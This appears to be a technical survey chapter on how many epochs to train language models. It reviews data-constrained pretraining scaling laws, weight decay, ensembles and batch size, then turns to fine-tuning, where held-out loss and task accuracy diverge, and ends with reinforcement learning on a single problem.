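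### When compute set the stopping point

A single pass needs no stopping rule, because every step uses fresh text. The practical question was how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues summarised the results of many such runs in the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

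Here L is the held-out loss at the end of training. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. For a fixed product N·D, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model past that point would still lower its loss, but using the same compute to train a larger model would lower it more.

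This advice requires ever more text. According to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025), web text grows by about 3% each year, while the compute used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, quadruples each year.

### A formula in which repetition never hurts

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla law to repeated text in *Scaling data-constrained language models*. They replaced the number of tokens D with an effective number,

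U·(1 + R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that describes how quickly repeated text loses its value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted this formula to their own runs and found R* to be about 7.8. Four epochs are then worth 3.5 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 7.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 8.8.

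Under this formula, an extra epoch may fail to lower the loss but can never raise it, so the only reason to stop is to save compute. Muennighoff and colleagues knew of runs in which the loss rose but, as Kim and colleagues point out, removed most of them before fitting the formula. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) later compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text. About a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the formula cannot represent.

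### Held-out loss on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text with no limit on compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a held-out set of 4 million tokens. They did a separate training run for each number of epochs, because the step size was scheduled to reach zero at the end of the run. The stopping point in these experiments is therefore the planned length of a run, not a point partway through a single run.

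With standard settings, the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell and then rose as the number of epochs increased, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models did not solve the problem, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model even with the number of epochs tuned for each size.

Stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which pulls them towards zero much as a ridge penalty does. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2. Tuning weight decay for each model size doubled the best number of epochs, and the loss then fell steadily as models grew. The loss extrapolated to an infinitely large model was 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the standard settings.

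Strong weight decay also makes the held-out loss hard to interpret during a run. In an example with a 300-million-parameter model, the loss fell much more slowly at first than with the usual weight decay, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. Someone who compared the two runs halfway and kept the one with the lower loss would have stopped the better run.

Kim and colleagues gained even more from ensembles, which average the outputs of several independently trained models. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. As more models were added, the loss approached a fitted limit of 3.34. Training each model for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered that limit to 3.27, even though these settings were worse for a single model. The best time to stop training a model therefore depends on whether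 it will be used alone or in an ensemble.

The largest ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that the standard settings would need an estimated 3.75 times as much text to match. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of an eight-member ensemble's improvement when trained on the original text plus text generated by that ensemble.

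### Deriving the best number of epochs

Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm from repetition directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the one-epoch runs and used it to predict the loss of the others as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual loss was higher, and the difference grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model and shrank with the amount of unique text. The simplest version of their law adds one term for this:

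L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Repeated text still reduces the third term, but each extra epoch adds P·N/U to the loss. To find the best number of epochs, write k for 1 + R and set the derivative with respect to k to zero:

βB·U^(−β)·k^(−β−1) = P·N/U

The left side is the benefit of a little more training, which shrinks as k grows. The right side is its cost, which stays the same. Solving for k gives

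k = (βB·U^(1−β) / (P·N))^(1/(1+β))

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the fitted constants are B = 4,964, β = 0.427 and P = 0.0231, so

k ≈ 3,000·U^0.40 / N^0.70

Doubling the size of the model lowers the best number of epochs by 38%, and doubling the amount of text raises it by 32%. Doubling both lowers it by 19%.

For 300 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the best number is 7.4. The other constants (E = 1.838, A = 217 and α = 0.300) give the predicted loss:

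| Epochs | Cost of too little text | Cost of repetition | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 3.34 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 3.28 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Kim and colleagues provide an independent check, since they used a different collection of web text and different step sizes. They tried only powers of two, so the comparison is rough.

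| Parameters | Best epochs from the formula | Best epochs found by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 12 | 8 |
| 300 million | 7.4 | 8 |
| 600 million | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.5 | 4 |

The one-term penalty explains 95% of the variance in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. A version with four fitted constants explains 99%. Its penalty grows as R^1.68, so each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before. For the 300-million-parameter model, this version gives a best number of epochs of about 7.0, nearly the same as the one-term penalty gives.

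### Training the models that each law recommends

A formula can fit past runs well and still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the amount of text and compute, used three laws to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, and trained models with the resulting settings. They used the four-constant version of their own law. The last number in each cell is the perplexity, the exponential of the held-out loss, so lower is better.

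| Unique tokens | Operations | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

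Each time, the new law recommended a larger model and fewer epochs than the two older laws did, and this gave the lowest perplexity. Between the last two rows, the compute doubles and the text stays the same, yet the models recommended by the older laws get worse. The smallest difference, 18.48 against 18.65, is probably not due to chance, because repeating two of the runs changed the perplexity by at most 0.04.

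Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to constants taken from Hoffmann's runs. With those constants, the older formula explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff's own one-epoch runs. When the constants are fitted to those one-epoch runs, the formula also recommends larger models and fewer epochs.

The new law also has a weakness, because its penalty is zero in the first epoch, however large the model. At high compute, it therefore predicts that huge models trained for very few epochs are best. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the predicted optimum was 3 billion parameters and two epochs. This gave a perplexity of 23.1, slightly worse than the 22.9 reached with half the compute. With 500 million tokens, increasing compute from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations raised perplexity from 17.7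 to 18.2.

Large models can do worse than smaller ones even after one epoch. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that after one pass over 100 million tokens, a model with 72 million parameters had a held-out loss of 4.87, while one with 1.4 billion had a loss of 5.30.

### Weight decay moves the best epoch later

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the repetition constant P by about 70% in their runs. With all the constants refitted, the best number of epochs for a model with 300 million parameters and a training set of 200 million tokens rises from 7.4 to about 14.

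Stronger weight decay adds bias, as in ridge regression. Raising it from 0.1 to 3.0 makes P 29 times smaller but increases the constant E from 1.84 to 2.79, so the model predicts poorly even when text is plentiful. The best weight decay is therefore higher when text is scarce and compute is ample. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the recommended run at weight decay 1.0 reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 at 0.1. It had 1 billion parameters and trained for six epochs instead of two.

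Xu and colleagues found a similar shift on 100 million tokens, with one exception. Tuning weight decay and step size raised the best number of epochs from 16 to 32 for a 140-million-parameter model and from 8 to 16 for a 257-million-parameter model, but lowered it from 32 to 16 for a 664-million-parameter model. For their 1.4-billion-parameter model, increasing the text from 100 million to 400 million tokens raised the best number of epochs from 16 to 32 and lowered the best weight decay from 3.2 to 0.8.

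### Masked inputs and diffusion language models

Hiding parts of repeated text is another way to make it less repetitive. Xu and colleagues trained each model simultaneously on the original text and on a copy in which a special symbol replaced up to half of the input tokens, chosen at random. The model still had to predict the next token. This makes it harder for the model to rely on details that occur in only one passage.

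With weight decay tuned, masking lowered the held-out loss at every model size, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. For very large models, the estimated benefit was equal to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. But Xu and colleagues used the number of epochs that was best without masking, so the experiment cannot show whether masking changes the best stopping point.

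Diffusion language models suggest that varying the prediction task may delay overfitting on repeated text. They learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, so the model faces new prediction problems in every epoch even though the text is the same. Training on 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues found the lowest held-out loss at epoch 789 for a model with 140 million parameters, epoch 483 for 257 million and epoch 141 for 664 million. The first two runs were planned to last 800 and 500 epochs, so their minima came almost at the end, and longer runs might have reached lower losses.

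Being able to train for so long does not make diffusion models better. At 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the two are roughly equal. Most of the diffusion models' earlier advantage came from comparing them with ordinary models that had too little weight decay.

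### Batch size and repacking

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that settings chosen for a single pass can make repeated training stop far too early. The experiments used 1 billion unique tokens, divided into sequences of 4,096. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a series of changes moved the best epoch from 8 to 32:

| Training method | Best epoch | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
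| Batches of 512 sequences | 8 | 3.124 |
| Batches of 64 sequences | 20 | 2.977 |
| Also repacking the text | 24 | 2.971 |
| Also sharing and decaying the embeddings | 32 | 2.946 |

For a 153-million-parameter model, tuning the batch size moved the best epoch from 40 to 112, and the remaining changes moved it to 240.

Smaller batches make each step noisier, which appears to keep the model from fitting the training text too closely. Late in training, the run with batches of 512 sequences had a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss than the run with batches of 64. Reducing the batch size to 16 did not help further, because the model took so many steps that it again fitted the training text better and new text worse.

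Eight epochs with the large batches take about 3,800 steps, while 20 epochs with the smaller ones take about 76,000. The best stopping point therefore varies whether it is measured in epochs or in steps.

Repacking means shuffling the documents and cutting them into new sequences for every epoch, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same sequence twice. Repacking made little difference with batches of 64, but with batches of 512 it moved the best epoch from 8 to 24. Noise from small batches and variety from repacking seem to have some of the same effects.

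Some training methods exempt embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, from weight decay. Applying weight decay to them accounted for most of the last improvement in the table. Using the same embeddings for input and output made almost no difference without weight decay on the embeddings.

The order of the repetitions also matters. Chai and Xiong found that training on one block of text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repetitions across the whole run.

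### What averaging several models removes

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, by Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), offers an explanation of why ensembles help and why their members should train longer. Suppose K models train on the same data and differ only in their random starting points. Let S be the average squared error of one model on new examples, and let C be the average product of two models' errors on the same example. The squared error of the averaged prediction contains K squares and K(K − 1) products, all divided by K², so on average it is

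C + (S − C)/K

C is the error that the models share, either because they all failed to learn the same part of the pattern or because they all learned the same error from the training data. S − C is the variance between the models, which comes from their random differences. Averaging K models divides this variance by K and leaves the shared error unchanged.

Yang and colleagues calculated how the shared error and the variance change during training in a solvable case. Each model is a linear regression on its own random set of features, the labels have no noise, and the number of parameters equals the number of examples. Late in training, the shared error levels off while the variance grows like √t, where t is the training time. Because the late growth is all variance, a large enough ensemble removes most of it.

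In one version of the problem, the loss late in training is approximately

c + a/t + b√t/K

where a, b and c are constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best stopping time of (2aK/b)^(2/3), so an ensemble with eight times as many members should train four times as long. If more of the target lies along the strongest directions, the best time grows in proportion to K. If more lies along weak directions, the shared error itself reaches a minimum and then rises, so the best time stays bounded however many members there are.

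They compared this with language models of 85 million parameters, trained at a constant step size without weight decay. On training sets of 10 to 100 million tokens, the held-out loss of a single model reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs. They then trained 20 such models on 20 million tokens and averaged K of them, for different values of K. The part of the loss that averaging reduces shrank roughly as 1/K, as the theory predicts. Its size hardly changed over the first 1,000 steps, or about seven epochs, and then grew about tenfold by epoch 40.

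The best stopping point also came later for ensembles, but the effect was smaller than in the solvable case. The best training time grew as K^0.27 for an ensemble of K models, so four models should train about 45% longer than one. Yang and colleagues describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative. In the theory, the steady growth of the variance depends on having equal numbers of parameters and examples, and the equivalent condition for a language model is unclear. Kim and colleagues also found that ensemble members should train for longer, in their case for twice as many epochs.

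For a given training budget, averaging can also be better than building a larger model. At 100 million tokens, averaging four of the 85-million-parameter models gave a loss 0.16 lower than that of a single model twice as wide, with about as many parameters as the four combined.

### Why the best epoch counts differ so much

Even among models of roughly the same size, the best number of epochs varies by a factor of about 100:

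| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Training method | Best epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 150M | 200M | Usual weight decay | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 85M | 10–100M | No weight decay, constant step size | 9–14 |
| Chai and Xiong | 127M | 1B | Same method for all sizes | 15 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150M | 200M | Tuned weight decay | 16 |
| Xu and colleagues | 140M | 100M | Tuned weight decay | 32 |
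| Min | 153M | 1B | Before tuning the batch size | 40 |
| Min | 153M | 1B | All changes | 240 |
| Xu and colleagues | 140M | 100M | Diffusion | 789 |

The amount of text explains only a small part of the variation in the best number of epochs. In the formula derived from the law of Lovelace and colleagues, five times as much text raises that number by a factor of 1.9. Most of the variation comes from the training method, so a number such as "four epochs" means little without a description of how the model was trained.

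The studies also define the stopping point differently. Yang and colleagues located each minimum within a single run at a constant step size. Kim and colleagues compared complete runs of different lengths, each with a step size that shrank to zero. The best point on a long run may differ from the best length for a complete run.

Studies of model size seem to conflict partly because some keep the text fixed and others add text as the model grows. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh text, depends almost entirely on the number of extra epochs times N/U and grows as the 1.07th power of that product. This is close to the linear penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, although the two studies used different optimisers and text. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion,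 but it barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. Kim and colleagues, who tuned weight decay, likewise found that the best number of epochs stayed near 16 at a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens.

Most of these studies found that more text allows more epochs when the model size is fixed, and Yan, Wen and colleagues proved the same for linear regression. But in Yang and colleagues' runs, the best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9 as the text grew from 10 to 100 million tokens. The constant step size or the lack of weight decay may be responsible, but none of the studies tests this.

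### The best epoch for a compute budget

Training a model for the number of epochs that gives its lowest loss is usually not the best use of compute, because the last part of that training brings almost no improvement. As long as a larger model would do better, the same compute is better used to train one for fewer epochs.

Under Chai and Xiong's fitted law, loss for a fixed text and a limited compute budget is lowest at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, counting repeated tokens. With 1 billion unique tokens, a 127-million-parameter model reaches that ratio after two or three epochs, but its held-out loss keeps falling until about epoch 15. Stopping after three epochs is right if the remaining compute could go to a larger model, but if the size is fixed, for instance because a larger model would cost too much to run, it is better to continue to epoch 15.

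The best model size and number of epochs both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles each, but on a fixed text this growth has a limit. For 500 million unique tokens, the fitted law of Chai and Xiong gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, where a repeated token is worth, on average, about half as much as a fresh one. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss however it is divided between model size and epochs, at least within the range of sizes they tested.

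The runs by Lovelace and colleagues imply that this limit is much higher. On the same amount of text, their model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs, did better than their model with 700 million, trained for five. Chai and Xiong used a different optimiser, and the largest model on their grid had 361 million parameters. Both studies suggest that a fixed text and training method limit how much compute is useful, but their results point to very different limits.

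Training can run out of time before it runs out of compute, because smaller batches need more steps and the steps must be done one after another. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Min found that large batches on 64 processors gave the lowest loss when there was time for only 8,000 steps, but smaller batches on 16 processors did better when there was time for 32,000. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, Min estimates that the loss would come within 0.001 of its minimum after about 214 epochs, which would take 22.6 years on about 6,000 processors. Min calls the figure illustrative because the extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested. If the estimate is even roughly right, such a run would reach its deadline long before the held-out loss began to rise.

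## Fine-tuning: when held-out loss and task performance disagree

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it further on example questions and answers. The loss is still minus the log-probability of each reference token, but users mostly care whether the model's answers are right. In several recent experiments, held-out loss rose with extra epochs while the share of right answers held steady or kept growing. The best epoch to stop at therefore depends on which loss one averages over the population, and also on what training comes next.

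### Two expected losses

For a question x with reference answer y, the two quantities are

token loss = E[−log p(y | x)]

task loss = the probability that an answer sampled from the model is wrong

Suppose a question has two correct solutions that are equally common among the reference answers. Three models give them these probabilities:

| Model | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Wrong answers | Token loss | Task loss |
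|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 2.31 | 0% |
| C | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.80 | 10% |

Only A minimises the token loss, but A and B both minimise the task loss. B never makes a mistake but has almost three times the token loss of C, so choosing between B and C by held-out loss would select C, which is worse at the task.

Held-out loss can also fall while task performance gets worse. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, a 2026 study of predicting people's opinions, one epoch of fine-tuning on real comments lowered the held-out token loss from 4.35 to 2.51. But the best fine-tuned models identified the commenter's position in only 19.5% of cases, compared with 27.8% for the original model.

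OpenAI saw this disagreement when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the held-out loss got worse after one epoch, but human ratings kept improving with more epochs. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs and chose the final model using scores from a second network that predicted human preferences.

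### Many passes over a few reasoning examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repeating a few examples with using many examples once each. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on between 200 and 51,200 worked solutions that reason at length before answering, with one example per update. The table shows runs of 51,200 updates each. The first number in each cell is the average score on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The second is the share of training tokens that matched the model's top prediction.

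| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% / 75.7% | 15.0% / 76.6% | 8.4% / 76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% / 84.1% | 25.4% / 84.2% | 21.8% / 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% / 92.2% | 33.4% / 91.6% | 29.1% / 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% / 98.0% | 37.6% / 97.7% | 25.7% / 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% / 100% | 36.2% / 100% | 22.9% / 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% / 100% | 30.4% / 100% | 12.4% / 100% |

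Training for a single pass gave the worst benchmark scores in all three models, even though Kopiczko and colleagues had tuned the step size for it. On a first pass, each step follows the slope of the expected token loss on average, so in theory a single pass should be best if token loss is what matters. For Olmo3-7B, the held-out loss rose with the number of epochs, while the benchmark score more than doubled.

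They propose stopping when the model predicts nearly every training token correctly, since the scores stop improving at about that point. Measuring this accuracy takes little compute and needs no held-out set, but it is only useful while accuracy is still rising. Accuracy is 100% at both 32 and 128 epochs, yet the score of Qwen3-4B falls by almost half between them. Some of that fall may come from training on only 400 examples, because runs with more epochs used fewer examples.

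Much of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers. Olmo3-7B models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so the one-epoch models could not score above 24%. The token that ends an answer is one among thousands in each example, so it has little effect on the average loss.

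Whether the examples were correct mattered little. Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training for 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 37.3% after training on correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, the model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over 2,500 solutions and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. More examples still helped when the number of passes stayed the same. After eight passes over the 20,000 solutions, in batches eight times as large, the model scored 66.0%.

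They also found that scores outside mathematics often fell early in training and then rose above their starting level. Someone who stopped training when these scores first fell would have concluded that training on mathematics harms other skills. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when they combined 16 epochs with a large step size that never shrank.

Repetition does not help with every kind of reasoning example. In *Zipping the Thought* (2026), 64 passes over 6,000 examples gave better results than one pass when the examples contained compressed reasoning, but worse results when they left the reasoning implicit.

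### Extra epochs on business tasks

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) viewed repetition much less favourably in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four customers' tasks, with 5,000 examples per task and separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case. By eight epochs it had risen 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the task score, which another language model assigned, held steady or rose.

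Fine-tuning also weakened other abilities. O'Neill and colleagues measured general instruction-following with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit requirements in a prompt. In about half of the cases, the score fell as epochs were added. The steepest reported fall was for Qwen3-8B on a customer-support task, where the untuned model scored 0.78 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Across all the cases, however, they found that most of the decline came from fine-tuning at all. Even two epochs lowered scores, and further epochs lowered them further. They conclude that the decline in other abilities should limit the number of epochs, since the task score does not.

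A high task score partly reflects how closely a model imitates answers made to pass, because a grader had revised the training answers until they passed the same evaluation later used to score the models. IFEval is independent of that process.

The results conflict less than the papers' titles do. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on 10,000 fresh examples gave a lower held-out loss than two passes over 5,000, which is consistent with the rising loss that Kopiczko and colleagues saw with repetition. The evidence on how fresh and repeated examples compare on task scores is weak, because O'Neill and colleagues tested those runs on only 50 examples each. Also, much of the gain from repetition in long reasoning came from fewer unfinished answers, a problem that business tasks may not have.

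The two groups measured forgetting differently. Kopiczko and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that many passes over 200 examples caused less forgetting than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. MMLU does not test whether the model still follows instructions. Ren and colleagues measured that with IFEval, and their 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.2% to 68.9% over eight epochs, but the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests. Extra epochs can therefore improve one ability while damaging another, and which abilities get worse depends on the model and the examples.

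The step size matters too. O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run without reducing the step size towards the end. The held-out loss was about the same, but the IFEval score fell from 0.39 to 0.15. This is only one run, but it suggests that repetition is not the only cause of the damage.

### Why the answers can stay right

The best-supported explanation for the rising loss is overconfidence, as in model B above. A model that strongly prefers one correct solution gives low probability to all the others, many of which appear in the held-out set. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics for ten epochs. Between epochs 3 and 10, its perplexity on the test solutions grew more than fourfold, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.6% to 76.4%.

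They tested this explanation by multiplying each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so that confident predictions count for less. After ten epochs, this more than halved the test perplexity, and GSM8K accuracy was again 76.4%. This suggests that overconfidence causes much of the rise in loss but isn't needed for the accuracy. The experiment does not explain why repetition improves accuracy.

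One possible reason is that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that ruins the answer, only 37% of 1,000-token answers avoid one, compared with 90% if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Sharper probabilities could therefore make sampled answers more reliable even as they raise the loss on other valid solutions.

A related idea is exposure bias. During fine-tuning the model always continues a reference answer, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests that this mismatch is why accuracy in its experiments kept improving until the fifth or sixth epoch, but does not test this. Kopiczko and colleagues offer another untested explanation, that repetition draws out abilities the model already has, which would fit the good results from training on wrong solutions. They leave the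 cause as an open problem.

Similar effects occur in ordinary prose. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) reports that people preferred the text of models that had heavily overfitted a very small set of samples. It speculates that a very low training loss encourages good words to become the model's top choice. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) instead attributes the improvement to a change in the network's internal geometry.

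### What a steady score can hide

A model can keep its score on familiar questions while getting worse at others. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy on six other benchmarks fell from 60.2% at epoch 3 to 58.1% at epoch 10. Adding a harmless opening sentence to the prompt also hurt the epoch-10 model more than the epoch-3 model. *EvoLM* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's performance on tasks like those in training levelled off after about eight epochs, while its performance on other tasks peaked after two to four.

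The later model's answers were also less varied. When Ruan and colleagues sampled three or more answers per question, the epoch-3 model was more likely than the later one to produce at least one correct answer. This matters if the next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers and training makes the correct ones more likely, because there is nothing to reinforce when every sample is wrong.

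*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of repeating fine-tuning data, using hundreds of models. Models fine-tuned for eight epochs scored higher than those fine-tuned for two, but lower after both had gone through reinforcement learning. A little repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

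They then compared ways to predict the final result from the fine-tuned model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

| Measured after fine-tuning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| At least one correct answer in 64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss is a poor measure of a model's current accuracy but a good predictor of how much the model can still improve. This holds only for models fine-tuned on the same data, because losses on different data are not comparable.

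Neither of the better predictors, held-out loss and the chance of at least one success in several attempts, is certain to work. *Solvent* (2026) trained a model to plan chemical syntheses. Three epochs of fine-tuning gave a higher success rate than one (32.9% against 26.4%), but after reinforcement learning the one-epoch model did better (53.4% against 47.4%). The held-out loss had largely levelled off after the first epoch, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts was higher after three epochs. The only warning was that entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, kept falling.

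### Reasoning that later training suppresses

Repetition can also leave a weakness that no test of accuracy at the end of fine-tuning reveals. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then trained it for one epoch on everyday instructions. Both stages changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The three versions had the same number of updates in the first stage:

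| Solutions in the first stage | Accuracy before the instructions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| The same 579 problems, a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The last row shows that repeating the same texts caused the harm, since returning to the same problems with new solutions did none. With a larger step size in the second stage, the model trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%, while the other two did not fall. The effect had the same direction in every repeat of the experiment on mathematics, but its size varied almost fivefold.

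Overconfidence alone does not explain the loss of robustness. Sheikh trained another version on solutions that favoured the model's most likely choices, using each solution once. This version stayed robust, even though its predictions moved three-quarters as far from the original model's as those of the version trained on repeated solutions. Sheikh suggests instead that repetition enlarges the adapter's weights, so that each later update changes the model more. The measured updates did move the model 1.6 times as far, but this has not been shown to cause the loss of robustness.

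The reasoning was still recoverable, since five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap left by the harsher instruction training. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss of reasoning in the ordinary second stage, but only reduced it in the harsher one. These results concern a skill the model already had, and fine-tuning all the weights in the first stage remains untested.

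### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch between token loss and task score, because the reward usually depends on whether the answer is right. The training score can still be misleading if it comes from very few problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single algebra problem. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to about the same level as training on 1,209 problems, which gave 35.9%.

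Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, but the average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the score rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's answers to the training problem mixed the correct solution with unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

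With both the single problem and the larger set, part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Rewarding only varied output, not correct answers, raised the score on one benchmark by 27 points. Training on a single problem therefore seems to bring out ability the model already has more than it teaches mathematics.

With all 1,209 problems, by contrast, the training score was still rising after 2,000 steps, although the benchmark scores had stopped improving noticeably after step 1,000. Whether the training score has saturated or is still rising is therefore not a reliable basis for deciding when to stop.

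When a model solves a problem every time, that problem normally stops contributing to training, because the method compares several answers to the same problem and learns from the differences in reward. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added wrong answers to such problems to restore a difference. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22% to 33% in 80 steps, as the model solved more problems and they joined the pool. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that problems the model always solves can still be useful.

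### What to measure before stopping

The right measurement depends on how people will use the model and whether it will receive more training:

| Purpose | Measure on examples kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Using the model's probabilities | Token loss and calibration |
| Answering questions like those in training | Correctness of complete answers, with unfinished ones counted as wrong |
| Serving as a general assistant | Task score, instruction-following and safety |
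| Starting reinforcement learning | Success in many attempts, held-out loss and entropy |
| Further fine-tuning on other data | Task score after a short trial of that training |
| Ending reinforcement learning | Accuracy on new problems |

Calibration needs a separate check, as it did in logistic regression. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the usefulness of a model's confidence scores could change considerably from one epoch to the next.

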